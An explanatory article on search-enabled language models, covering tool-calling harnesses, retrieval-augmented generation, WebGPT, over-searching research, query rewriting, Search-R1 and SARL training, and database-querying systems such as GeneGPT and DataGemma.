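# Search-Enabled Language Models and Trusted Sources: Queries, API Calls, Reliability and Safety

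## How a language model searches

A search-enabled language model can request searches, page fetches or database look-ups and read the results before it answers. An ordinary language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes from patterns it learned in training and has no record of anything after training ended. VentureBeat gave the example of a writing assistant built on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in the summer of 2020. When asked who was president of the United States after Donald Trump had left office, the assistant still named Trump, an error that one web search would have corrected.

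The web contains mistakes, advertising and text written to mislead, so the organisation that runs a search-enabled model (its operator) may want to limit where the model searches. A trusted source here means a site or database that the operator has decided the model may rely on, though its content may still be false or unsafe.

### The parts and the order in which they work

Lambert's 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* divides a present-day system into model weights, tools and a harness. The weights are the trained network, and the tools are actions the model can request, such as web search. The harness is the ordinary software around the weights that carries out these requests and feeds the results back to the model.

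Before the user types anything, the harness places a description of each tool in the model's context, which is the text the model can read at that moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any search results. Each description gives the tool's name, purpose and parameters. A search tool's main parameter is the query. The harness then adds the user's question to the context, and the model begins to write. If the question needs outside information, a model trained to use tools writes a tool call, which is structured text that other software executes, such as a search with its query.

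The harness then reads the tool call and sends the search engine an API (application programming interface) call, which is a request to another program in a fixed format, with a named operation and parameters. When the results arrive, the harness adds them to the context and runs the model again. The model may write another tool call with a new query, or it may write the answer. Lambert's version of this loop takes about a dozen lines of code and sends the user the first output that contains no tool call.

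The model only produces tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. It cannot connect to the internet itself, so every search passes through software that the operator can inspect and change. This software, called a harness, also affects the quality of the answers. The same model behaves very differently in different harnesses, as Lambert points out, so a published score for a searching model measures the model and its harness together.

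### One look-up from start to finish

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, includes a complete example of a search for when the American mathematician Claude Shannon was born.

The model first announces the search in plain text. It then calls the tool `web_search` with one parameter, the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return a single result, which contains the address and title of Wikipedia's article on Shannon, the date the page was last updated, and the content in encrypted form. If the conversation continues, the developer's program must send the encrypted content back unaltered. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation attached to that sentence includes the article's address, its title, and a passage with Shannon's full name, his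 dates of birth and death, and the start of a list of his professions. The response ends with a usage record of one search, 6,039 tokens read and 931 written.

The citation supports the date but not the birthplace, because Anthropic caps the cited passage at 150 characters and this one ends before any birthplace appears. A reader has to open the article to confirm Petoskey. The example shows the format of a look-up, but it is slightly artificial, since Claude normally answers from established facts like this one without searching. A more typical search would be for a share price or a recent announcement.

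The example leaves out two outcomes that developers need to distinguish. A failed search returns an error code inside a response that otherwise reports success, while a search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list. An application that treats a failed search as an empty one will tell users that no information exists when the search service was only overloaded.

Harder questions take more searches. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three, while a comparison across several companies or products can take ten or more. It charges $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of the text the model reads. The text cost grows with each round because earlier results stay in the context and count as input again. Developers can cap the number of searches. Newer versions of the tool also let Claude write and run a short program to filter the results, so that only the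 relevant parts enter the context.

A search takes a query and returns a list of results, while a page fetch takes one address and returns the text found there. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Web search*, lists three actions that may appear in the log: `search`, `open_page` and `find_in_page`, which looks for a phrase within a page. The log can also include every address the model consulted. These often outnumber the citations, so someone checking an answer can see which pages the model retrieved but did not cite.

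### Retrieval without the loop

There is an older way to put outside text in front of a model. In retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG, software finds documents related to the question and places them in the context, and the model writes its answer from them. The name comes from a system that Patrick Lewis and colleagues published in 2020. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, a 2021 paper from OpenAI, give the rule by which systems of that family pick a passage:

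p(passage | query) ∝ exp( embed(passage) · embed(query) )

Here "embed" turns text into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar ones. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to give a score. The exponential turns each score into a positive weight, and scaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the probabilities. A passage that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be retrieved.

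Lewis's team could train the retriever and the answering model together because every step in the formula is smooth. Joint training is not possible with a commercial search engine, but Nakano and colleagues accepted this limitation to get a powerful engine with an up-to-date index.

Developers now use the term "RAG" more loosely. *Agentic Search*, a documentation page for the chat interface Open WebUI, uses "traditional RAG" for a mode in which the interface analyses the prompt and decides whether to search. In the alternative mode, the model decides if and when to search. The page warns that small models may struggle with the multi-step reasoning this requires.

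### Requests that read and requests that change things

A search tool sends requests to other people's computers, and some requests do more than fetch information. The thoughtbot article *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains to web developers that clicking a link sends a GET request, which asks a server for information. Submitting a form sends a POST request, which sends information to the server and can trigger an email or some other lasting change.

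A read-only action is a request meant to retrieve information without changing anything on the server. Web engineers call such requests "safe". A state-changing request alters something on the server, such as by placing an order or editing a page. A request meant to be read-only can still cause changes. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, part of a reference site for web developers, the application behind each website is responsible for keeping GET requests read-only, because the server software cannot enforce the rule. Following a link sends a GET request, and a careless programmer can build a shop in which doing so places an order. Even a well-built site may record the visit in its logs, a change the visitor did not request.

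The opposite confusion is at least as common. Many services accept read-only queries by POST, because a long query may not fit in a web address and because addresses are more likely to be logged than the body of a request. An outsider cannot tell from such a request whether it searches or changes something. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) addresses this by defining a new type of request, QUERY, which carries the query in its body, like POST, and is explicitly read-only, like GET. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026. Requests to services that still take queries by POST remain ambiguous. A harness that allows every GET and blocks every POST will therefore block harmless look-ups and still allow the occasional GET that does damage.

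### From looking things up to acting

Proto-agentic behaviour occurs when a system meant only to look things up chooses a sequence of outside actions to find an answer. The phrase is a working description, not an established term. Even "agent" has had no settled meaning. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and used Google's Gemini model to sort them into 13 groups. He then adopted his own definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, by Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, uses a stricter definition that requires models to reason, act and interact.

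By Willison's definition, a model that searches, reads and searches again is already an agent. It runs the same loop as other agents, so the prefix "proto" refers to its limited purpose and permissions. The operator wants only an answer and intends every action along the way to be read-only.

| System | What determines the next search | What it can change elsewhere | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
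| One fixed search before answering | The surrounding software, which always runs the search | Nothing, by design | Below proto-agentic |
| A loop that chooses its own next query | The model, after reading earlier results | Nothing, by design | Proto-agentic |
| An agent that can also write, buy or log in | The model, in service of a wider task | Files, orders, accounts | Fully agentic |

OpenAI's current products use both of the first two designs. Its search models for an older programming interface always search before they respond. In the newer interface, the model decides whether to search, and GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), can refine its searches as it reads. For the last row, *Before AI agents act for us* (Omena, Tucci and Kishwar) gives the examples of ChatGPT's Agent mode, Opera's Neon and Perplexity's Comet, which belong to a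 class of assistants that browse, manage calendars and even shop for the user. The paper describes search inside a language model as a middle layer between the ordinary search engine and these agents.

Replacing one fixed search with a loop lets the model decide what to do next. Turning that loop into a full agent may require no change to the model. If the harness is given a password or a tool that submits forms, the same loop that compared prices can place an order.

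### WebGPT and what followed

In 2021, OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that operated a text-only web browser. OpenAI said the aim was to copy how people research questions online. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page, the passages saved so far, its past actions and the number of actions left. It then had to respond with one command, which could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, jump to the top, go back, quote a passage or stop browsing. Any other output used up an action and had no effect.

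Nakano and colleagues print a sample of the summary their model received at each step, for a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. Its record of past actions shows that the model searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", clicked on a page from a birdwatching site, saved one quotation and returned to the results, with 96 actions left. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations; if it had saved none, it wrote no answer. The browser had no command for filling in forms, so the model could only search Bing and follow existing links.

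GPT-3 had never seen these commands. Contractors therefore used the same browser to answer questions themselves, and the team trained the model to imitate about 6,200 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. Imitation alone was unlikely to carry the model far beyond the people it copied, so contractors also compared some 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used about 16,000 of those judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

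P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that leads by one point thus has a 73% chance of being preferred. The best version of WebGPT browsed and answered each question 64 times and kept the answer with the highest score. Judges preferred that version to the purely imitative model 68% of the time. They preferred a version trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores by trial and error, to the imitative model 58% of the time.

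Judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those contractors had written with the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, because both sets of answers in that comparison had sources to check and were written in similar styles. That figure still measures preference rather than truth. The judges did no research of their own; they checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and any two of them agreed only 73% of the time.

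A trivia test shows more clearly what searching contributed. After a little extra training, GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to 58.7% of questions in TriviaQA, a collection from quiz websites. With the same extra training and WebGPT's output to read, it reached 69.5%. On questions with no overlap with the training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. The comparison slightly favours WebGPT because its training included 143 TriviaQA demonstrations.

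Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to trigger common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but short of human performance. When asked whether somebody who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that a wish can come true by the power of thought. In cases like this, the search loop ran as designed, but the model quoted an unreliable source.

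Other laboratories were connecting models to search in the same period. VentureBeat reported that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 queried the internet for current information on topics such as films and television, and that Google's conversational model LaMDA checked its statements against web sources. DeepMind, Google's sister company, used a fixed procedure instead of a loop. Its system took the top 20 pages from a Google search, selected 50 paragraphs, generated four answers from each and picked the best of the 200. In late 2022 the ReAct paper combined written reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. According to Lambert, every modern agent still follows this pattern.

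Laboratories have since turned to reinforcement learning, the method that had added least to WebGPT, to train models to search. According to Lambert's figures, NVIDIA's 2026 model Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 14.3 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after imitation training and 31.0 after reinforcement learning. Its score reached 44.4 after further training on text it wrote itself, which several specialist models graded. Today's research assistants run the same loop for much longer. For reports that draw on many sources, OpenAI recommends running GPT-6 Astra in the background for several minutes at its higher reasoning settings. It also lets developers lift the usual cap on how much text the searches may return.

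## Deciding when to search, and writing and revising queries

For almost every question, a search-enabled model must decide whether to search, what to search for first, whether the results are enough, how to revise the query if they are not, and when to stop. An early mistake tends to affect later queries, because the model writes each one after reading the previous results.

### Whether to search

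A search helps when the answer has changed since training or when the model never learned it. It wastes time and money when the model already knows the answer, and it can make the response worse when the question has no answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search after searching has stopped improving the result. To measure it, they built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). The rest leave out essential information, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the American state. The right response to all of them is to abstain. The study counts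 a response as an abstention if it says there is no answer to give, corrects the premise or asks what the user meant.

The team matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that a model could not score well by reacting to topic or wording. It also dropped questions that a search might make answerable. One asked when a character in the television series *Outer Banks* died. An older dataset had labelled it unanswerable because the character was still alive at the time.

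Nine models answered the questions with and without search. When searching, they could make up to ten look-ups in a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% without search to 68.8% with it, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 gained half a point. The evidence that search improves answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harms abstention. Grading adds some uncertainty too, since GPT-4o-mini marked the responses and a human annotator agreed with it on 84 of 100. All nine models predate 2026.

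Searching may discourage abstention because people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained correctly at least 89% of the time when every retrieved document contained such a sign, but at most 20% of the time when none did. These two rates come from different questions, so part of the gap may arise because some questions are easier to recognise as unanswerable. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied without search that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

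To put a price on unnecessary searches, Xie and colleagues introduce Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

TPC = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

The total covers every question, including those the model got wrong, and a correct abstention counts as a correct response. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice on each question. Each question adds 300 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,300 to the total. If the model gets half the questions right, its TPC is 4,600. Across the nine models, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765.

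The weight of 500 that TPC gives each search looks too low for the prices the paper cites, which are $5 per thousand queries for a search service and $0.60 per million output tokens for a model. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would be right for a model priced at $10 per million output tokens, so TPC understates the cost of searching for cheaper models.

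Most of the benefit comes from the first few searches. Raising the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to three increased its overall accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. At a limit of 19, accuracy was 60.1%, while TPC had risen from 722 to 9,120. To see how many searches models needed, the team also cut searches short on questions the models had answered correctly. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough.

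Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. Testing each question in a new conversation will miss this effect.

### Answering from memory when a search was needed

The GPT-3 writing assistant that still named Trump as president had no way to search. A search-enabled model can make the same mistake if it doesn't search, and attempts to reduce unnecessary searches can make such mistakes more common.

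*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce both errors. It builds on *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to search by rewarding correct final answers. In the AdaSearch tests, a Search-R1 model searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

An obvious way to reduce excessive searching is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gave a correct answer 1 point, minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer 0 points. The models searched less, but they also skipped searches when they did not know the answer.

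AdaSearch trains the decision whether to search separately, in two stages. In the first, the model practises answering each question from memory and with search, and earns a reward for a correct answer either way. The model then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough; otherwise it gets "no". In the second stage, the model learns to reason about whether it can answer from memory and predict the label. When a user asks a question, the model predicts the label, then answers under either the memory instructions or the search instructions.

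The labels depend on the model, since a larger one may be able to answer a question without searching when a smaller one can't. The table compares three training methods on two small models, with scores averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model and method | Correct answers | When it skipped the search, memory was right | When memory was enough, it skipped the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 38.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
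| Qwen2.5-3B, charge per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Search-R1 | 40.7% | 47.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, charge per search | 36.2% | 41.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% | 71.4% |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about two points less accurate. Searching less also reduces exposure to hostile pages. But when the Qwen model trained with AdaSearch answered from memory, it was wrong more often than right. Searching would not have corrected all of those answers, because even the model that always searched got only 38.1% right.

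An operator who worries more about wrong answers than about cost can raise the threshold for the "yes" label above one half. In the team's tests, this led to more searches and more correct answers. But the test questions have fixed answers, so the results do not show whether a model would detect that a fact it learned has since changed.

### Writing the first query

Users write questions for a person to read, but search engines match them against pages. Query reformulation means replacing a query with a new one, either to restate the user's question or to respond to earlier results. If a user writes, "My gran's on warfarin and fancies trying those cranberry tablets, is that all right?", a good first query might be "warfarin cranberry supplement interaction". The model drops the words that would not help a search engine, keeps the two substances, and adds "interaction", the term a medical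 page would use.

The rewritten query also has to include what the conversation leaves implicit. If the user then asks, "What about garlic?", the query needs the word "warfarin" again, because the search engine doesn't receive the earlier message. For the same reason, phrases such as "last March" need to be replaced with a month and year. The model may also direct a query to a named site.

Some questions need several queries. To find out whether Lisbon or Porto had more rain in March 2026, a model can look up each city separately. Neither search depends on the other, so the harness can run both at once. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) describes the whole process in three steps:

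queries = rewrite(question)

documents = retrieve(queries)

answer = respond(question, documents)

The last step uses the user's original question, so if a rewritten query leaves something out, the model may still detect the omission when it compares the documents with that question. The paper's own contribution addresses vocabulary by training the rewriting model on a specialist collection of documents before teaching it to write queries for them.

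Researchers were training models to write queries before today's chatbots existed. In active question reformulation, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, a model learns to reword a question in several ways, send each version to a question-answering system and choose among the answers. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to web search and large language models, in a method called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read.

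In its simplest form, Rewrite-Retrieve-Read prompts ChatGPT to think through the question and write search queries for any information it needs. It can write one query, several or none. Software sends the queries to Bing, and ChatGPT answers from the results.

Ma and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 770 million weights, to do the rewriting. They collected queries that ChatGPT had written and kept those that led to correct answers. The small model first learned to imitate these. It then wrote queries of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusted it according to how well they worked:

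reward = exact match + a × word overlap + b × hit − c × distance from the starting model

Exact match is 1 if the final answer is identical to the reference answer, and word overlap gives partial credit. The "hit" is +1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and −1 otherwise. This term rewards a query that found the right page even if ChatGPT then misread it. The last term discourages large departures from the model's earlier behaviour, and a, b and c set the weight of each part. Ma and colleagues report consistent improvements from rewriting. They needed no access to the internals of Bing or ChatGPT, so the approach would also work for an operator who rents both.

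### Reading the results and changing the query

Sometimes a model cannot write its second query until it has read the results of the first. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a model looking for the date of birth of Emilie Hegh Arntzen's mother. The model first searched for who Arntzen was. The results described a Norwegian handball player and named her mother, Hanne Hegh. The model then searched for Hegh, and in its third query searched for when Hegh, "the Norwegian handball player", was born. The answer was 27 April 1960.

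Each query used information from the previous results. The last query also included Hegh's nationality and sport, which helped to rule out other people with the same name. Splitting the question at the start would not have worked, because the model did not yet have the mother's name.

ReAct made this kind of revision common by having the model write out its reasoning between searches. According to Ma and colleagues, ReAct relied on prompting alone. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other systems from the same period. FLARE refined its query repeatedly as it retrieved text and wrote its answer, while RQ-RAG could rewrite, split up or disambiguate a query.

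Before revising a query, the model must judge whether it already has enough information. Lee and colleagues use a checklist for this. The model lists the facts it must establish, working only from the question so that the search results cannot influence the list. It then checks whether it tried to establish each fact before settling on an answer. If there is reasonable doubt about any fact, the search is incomplete.

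For the Arntzen question, the list would contain the mother's identity and her date of birth. A page with Arntzen's own date of birth would look relevant but provide neither item. The model can also use the list to write its next query, which should target a missing item and include any identifying details found so far.

### How Search-R1 trains a model to search

Prompting gives a model instructions for searching but no practice at it. Human demonstrations, such as those used to train WebGPT, provide practice but are expensive to collect. Search-R1 trains a model without demonstrations, using questions with known answers, and the model learns on its own which searches help.

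Training begins with a rollout, a complete attempt at one question. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search if it lacks knowledge, and to answer when it needs nothing more. The model encloses each query or answer in special markers, and the software inserts the search results between markers of its own. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again. The instructions set no limit on searches, but the software limits the number of actions. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches that limit.

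The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. There is no reward for a well-written query or a good choice of page.

Jin and colleagues tested two ways of using rewards to update the model. The easier one to follow is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the rewards. If two of five attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.4, so the successful attempts score 0.6 above average and the failures 0.4 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failures. A limit on the size of each update keeps training stable.

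This comparison also helps explain why Search-R1 models search so much. When the answer is right, the reward gives the same credit to all the text the model wrote, so it does not penalize unnecessary queries. The reward also ignores whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

The transcript of a rollout mixes two kinds of text, because the search results sit between passages that the model wrote. Jin and colleagues therefore give each token a value I, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the search engine. Training uses the average

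loss = sum of (I × loss on each token) / sum of I

Multiplying by zero removes the retrieved text from the calculation, which is called masking. The model can still use the search results to write its next query, but training does not treat them as the model's own output. Without the mask, a correct answer would also train the model to reproduce the web pages it had retrieved, including any errors and advertising. A wrong answer would train it to avoid the wording of those pages, even if they were accurate.

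Later systems also leave retrieved text out of training. *R-Search* (2025) argues that this text adds noise to training and pulls it away from its goal. It does train on the notes its model writes about the evidence, since the model is responsible for those. *MaskSearch* (2025) leaves out retrieved text both when its model imitates examples and when it learns by trial and error.

Jin and colleagues report relative improvements over RAG systems, across seven sets of questions, of 41% for a model with seven billion weights and 20% for one with three billion. They scored answers by exact match, which limits what these results can show, because a model gets full marks for a correct answer even if its searches did not support it, and no marks for a correct answer in different words.

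### Knowing what is still missing

Lee and colleagues use the term "search-state awareness" for a model's ability to recognise what it has found and what it still needs. Their training method, SARL, adds a review to Search-R1's loop. After answering, the model rereads the record of its search in a fresh context and applies the checklist described above. If it judges the search incomplete, the software returns the assessment to the original conversation and the model continues searching. The reward is

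total reward = final reward × 0.8^(n − 1) + 0.5 × review reward

where n is the number of reviews. A second review cuts the value of a correct final answer to 0.8, and a third cuts it to 0.64, so the model does better by searching thoroughly before its first answer. The review reward is 1 if the answer is correct afterwards, whether or not it was correct before. It is −0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −2 if a correct answer becomes wrong.

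The reviews take place only during training, but the finished model has learned to search more. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, it averaged 7.9 searches per question, compared with 3.2 for Search-R1. Average accuracy over ten test sets was 42.9% for SARL and 34.2% for Search-R1, though SARL took more than twice as long to train.

With random verdicts in place of the model's reviews, final accuracy on the validation questions was 41.2%, compared with 55.5% for the full method, so extra searching alone does not explain the improvement.

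To measure search-state awareness, the team sampled 100 search records from four sets of multi-step questions. GPT-5.2 judged whether the model's written reasoning identified both the information it had found and what was missing. SARL met both conditions and answered correctly in 42% of records, compared with 24% for Search-R1.

These percentages measure awareness and accuracy together. SARL answers more questions correctly, so it would have scored higher even if the two models had been equally good at tracking their searches. A better comparison is the share of records that failed at least one of the two awareness conditions, whatever the final answer. That share was 51% for SARL and between 65% and 76% for the other systems. SARL still did best, but it lost track of its search about half the time. The grader could also see the correct answer, although it was instructed not to let that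 affect its judgement of awareness. With a sample of 100, each percentage could be off by about ten points.

### How revision fails

A log of the queries and results is often enough to show where a search went wrong. The table lists five common failures.

| Failure | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query drift | A series of reformulations ends up asking a different question from the user's | Each query resembles the one before, but the last has little to do with the original question |
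| Assumed answer | The query includes the claim it should be checking | A name, cause or event appears in the query before any result has supported it |
| Near-identical repeats | The model rewords a query without using anything it has learned | Several queries share most of their words and return the same pages |
| Lost constraint | A date, place or other condition drops out | Later queries omit the condition, and no result confirms that the answer meets it |
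| Stopping early | The model answers before it has found everything it needs | Part of the question has no supporting result, or the reasoning mentions a gap just before the answer |

Drift from the user's question is easy to miss when each new query looks reasonable. Suppose a user asks whether leftover wall paint is safe for a baby's cot. The model searches for "wall paint ingredients", then "low-odour wall paint" and finally "best wall paint brands". Each query follows from the one before, but the last is about choosing a paint to buy instead of the safety of the paint the user already has. Comparing each query with the user's question, rather than only with the previous query, would expose the drift.

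Dropping a constraint from a query can be the right choice. If a search for a 2019 regulation finds nothing, searching again without the year may find the page that lists every version. The model then has to check that it uses the 2019 version. An automatic test that flags every dropped date will therefore produce false alarms unless it also checks whether a later result confirmed the date.

Lee and colleagues print a Search-R1 log in which the model fails twice. The model was asked to name a political office held by two successive occupants of a castle in Lauderdale, Scotland. After an unsuccessful first search, it searched for "What political office did the Earls of Lauderdale hold?", which left out the castle and the successive occupants. It then wrote that it could not give a specific answer without more information, but still answered "Earl of Lauderdale". That is an aristocratic title;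 the correct answer was Keeper of the Privy Seal of Scotland.

Another system in the study, AutoRefine, stopped even earlier. Asked for the father-in-law of Catherine I, Latin Empress, it made one search and named Philip I of Courtenay, her own father. It needed to identify her husband and then his father. AutoRefine is trained to refine what it finds, but here it used the refinement step only to state the wrong answer. A model may therefore not have checked anything, even when its log has a field labelled "reflection".

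The number of searches is an equally poor guide to accuracy. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, a system called ReSeek averaged 16 searches per question and got 15.7% right, while SARL averaged nine and got 27.2% right. It therefore helps to count distinct queries, as Lee and colleagues do when they follow a model's progress in training, and to check whether each one returned pages the model had not already seen.

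### One false premise, two sets of queries

In an invented example, a user asks, "Why did Norway leave the European Union in 1994?" Norway has never been a member. In 1994 its voters rejected a proposal to join. The table shows two ways the search might go.

| Step | Queries that check the premise | Queries that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| First query | "Norway European Union membership history" | "why did Norway leave the European Union 1994" |
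| Likely results | Pages saying that voters rejected membership in 1972 and 1994 | Pages about the 1994 referendum and the arguments for voting No |
| Second query | "Norway 1994 EU referendum reasons for No vote" | "Norway 1994 EU exit fishing farming sovereignty" |
| Likely results | Pages about fishing, farming and national control | More pages about the same arguments |
| Third query | None needed | "Norway economy after leaving EU" |
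| Likely results | None | Pages about Norway's prosperity outside the EU |
| Answer | Norway never joined, so it could not leave. Voters rejected membership in 1994, partly over fishing, farming and national control. | Norway left in 1994 because of concerns about fishing, farming and national control. |

Every page used for the wrong answer could be accurate. The No campaign did talk about fishing, and Norway has prospered outside the EU. The model used true facts to explain an event that never happened. A citation check limited to those facts would find support for each one.

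The log contains a warning, because the words "leave", "exit" and "leaving" come from the user and then from the model's queries, while the pages describe a vote on whether to join. A model that read the pages carefully could still recover after the first search. The second query makes this harder by adding details from the results to the false claim, which brings up more pages on the same arguments.

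The model can avoid basing a query on a false premise by checking whether an event happened before searching for why it happened. This takes at most one extra search, and often none, since a page on Norway's relations with the EU, for example, will cover both points. The check is most useful for questions that begin with "why", "when" or "how", because they are worded as if the event happened.

Xie and colleagues found a stranger case of the same failure. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini at first replied that dragons are mythical. With one search, it found the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and listed them as animals that eat rodents. It kept the user's premise by reversing which animal eats the other.

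### When to stop

A model can reasonably stop searching when its results support every part of the answer. It should also stop when new queries keep returning the same information, and then tell the user what it could not find. The operator needs to set a firm limit in the harness, because a model that has lost track of its search may not notice that it is repeating itself.

The right limit on searches depends on the task. Xie and colleagues suggest stopping early in casual conversation, while a medical question can justify more searching if that reduces the chance of an error. Legal research may need to be exhaustive. An operator can find a suitable limit by running the same questions with several limits and seeing where accuracy levels off, as it did for o4-mini after about three searches.

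Making a model reason for longer does not solve the problem. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on answerable questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstentions fell from 46.6% to 45.4% and TPC almost tripled.

The team got better results by telling the model that some questions have no answer and that "I don't know" is acceptable. Across six models, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and TPC fell by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions slipped from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding a few worked examples raised correct abstentions further, to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. Half the questions in this test had no answer, which is probably a much higher share than most services receive. If nearly every question has an answer, the lost accuracy could outweigh the gain, so an operator should test the instruction on questions from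 its own users.

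## Calling structured databases correctly

A structured database stores facts as records with fixed fields and accepts only certain requests, whereas a web search engine accepts almost any string of words and returns pages written for people. To use a structured database, a search-enabled model must choose an operation the database offers, fill in the parameters exactly, and interpret a reply that may be a single number. A slightly wrong request may return an accurate record about something else. This is less of a risk with web search, because a slightly wrong query often still finds the right page, and the text around a fact helps the model see what it refers to.

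### GeneGPT and the NCBI databases

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs dozens of public databases on genes, proteins and diseases. In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) got Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to query them without extra training. (Qiao Jin, the first author, is not the Jin of Search-R1.) The prompt contained a short instruction, descriptions of two NCBI services, four worked examples with real calls and replies, and the user's question.

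Each call was a web address containing an operation and its parameters. The operation `esearch` takes a search term and returns the IDs of matching records. Given those IDs, `efetch` returns the records and `esummary` returns summaries of them. Codex wrote an address followed by an arrow. When the surrounding software detected the arrow, it paused the model, sent the request, and pasted the reply into the text, and Codex continued from there.

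GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1 on nine tasks from GeneTuring, a set of genetics questions with 50 questions per task. Microsoft's new Bing, which combined a language model with web search, scored 0.44, and ChatGPT without search scored 0.12. The gap was widest for data that search engines don't index. When asked which chromosome carries a particular genetic variant, GeneGPT scored 0.98 and Bing 0.01. Bing did better at naming the genes related to a disease, scoring 0.84 against GeneGPT's 0.66, probably because many web pages discuss those genes.

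The 0.83 slightly overstates GeneGPT's performance, because it comes from a shorter prompt that the team chose after trying different versions on the same questions. The original prompt scored 0.80. In the same trials, GeneGPT failed every task when the prompt contained only one of the written descriptions, but with just a single worked example it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except matching DNA sequences.

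For 27 of the 450 questions, GeneGPT made the right call but the reply did not contain the answer. Seventeen of these were among the 50 questions about which chromosome carries a gene, and they account for every error on that task. One was about AC093802.1, a gene with no entry in NCBI's gene database.

### DataGemma and Data Commons

Google's Data Commons collects public statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and other bodies, and converts them to a common format. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Google's open Gemma models to query Data Commons. The resulting models were released as DataGemma.

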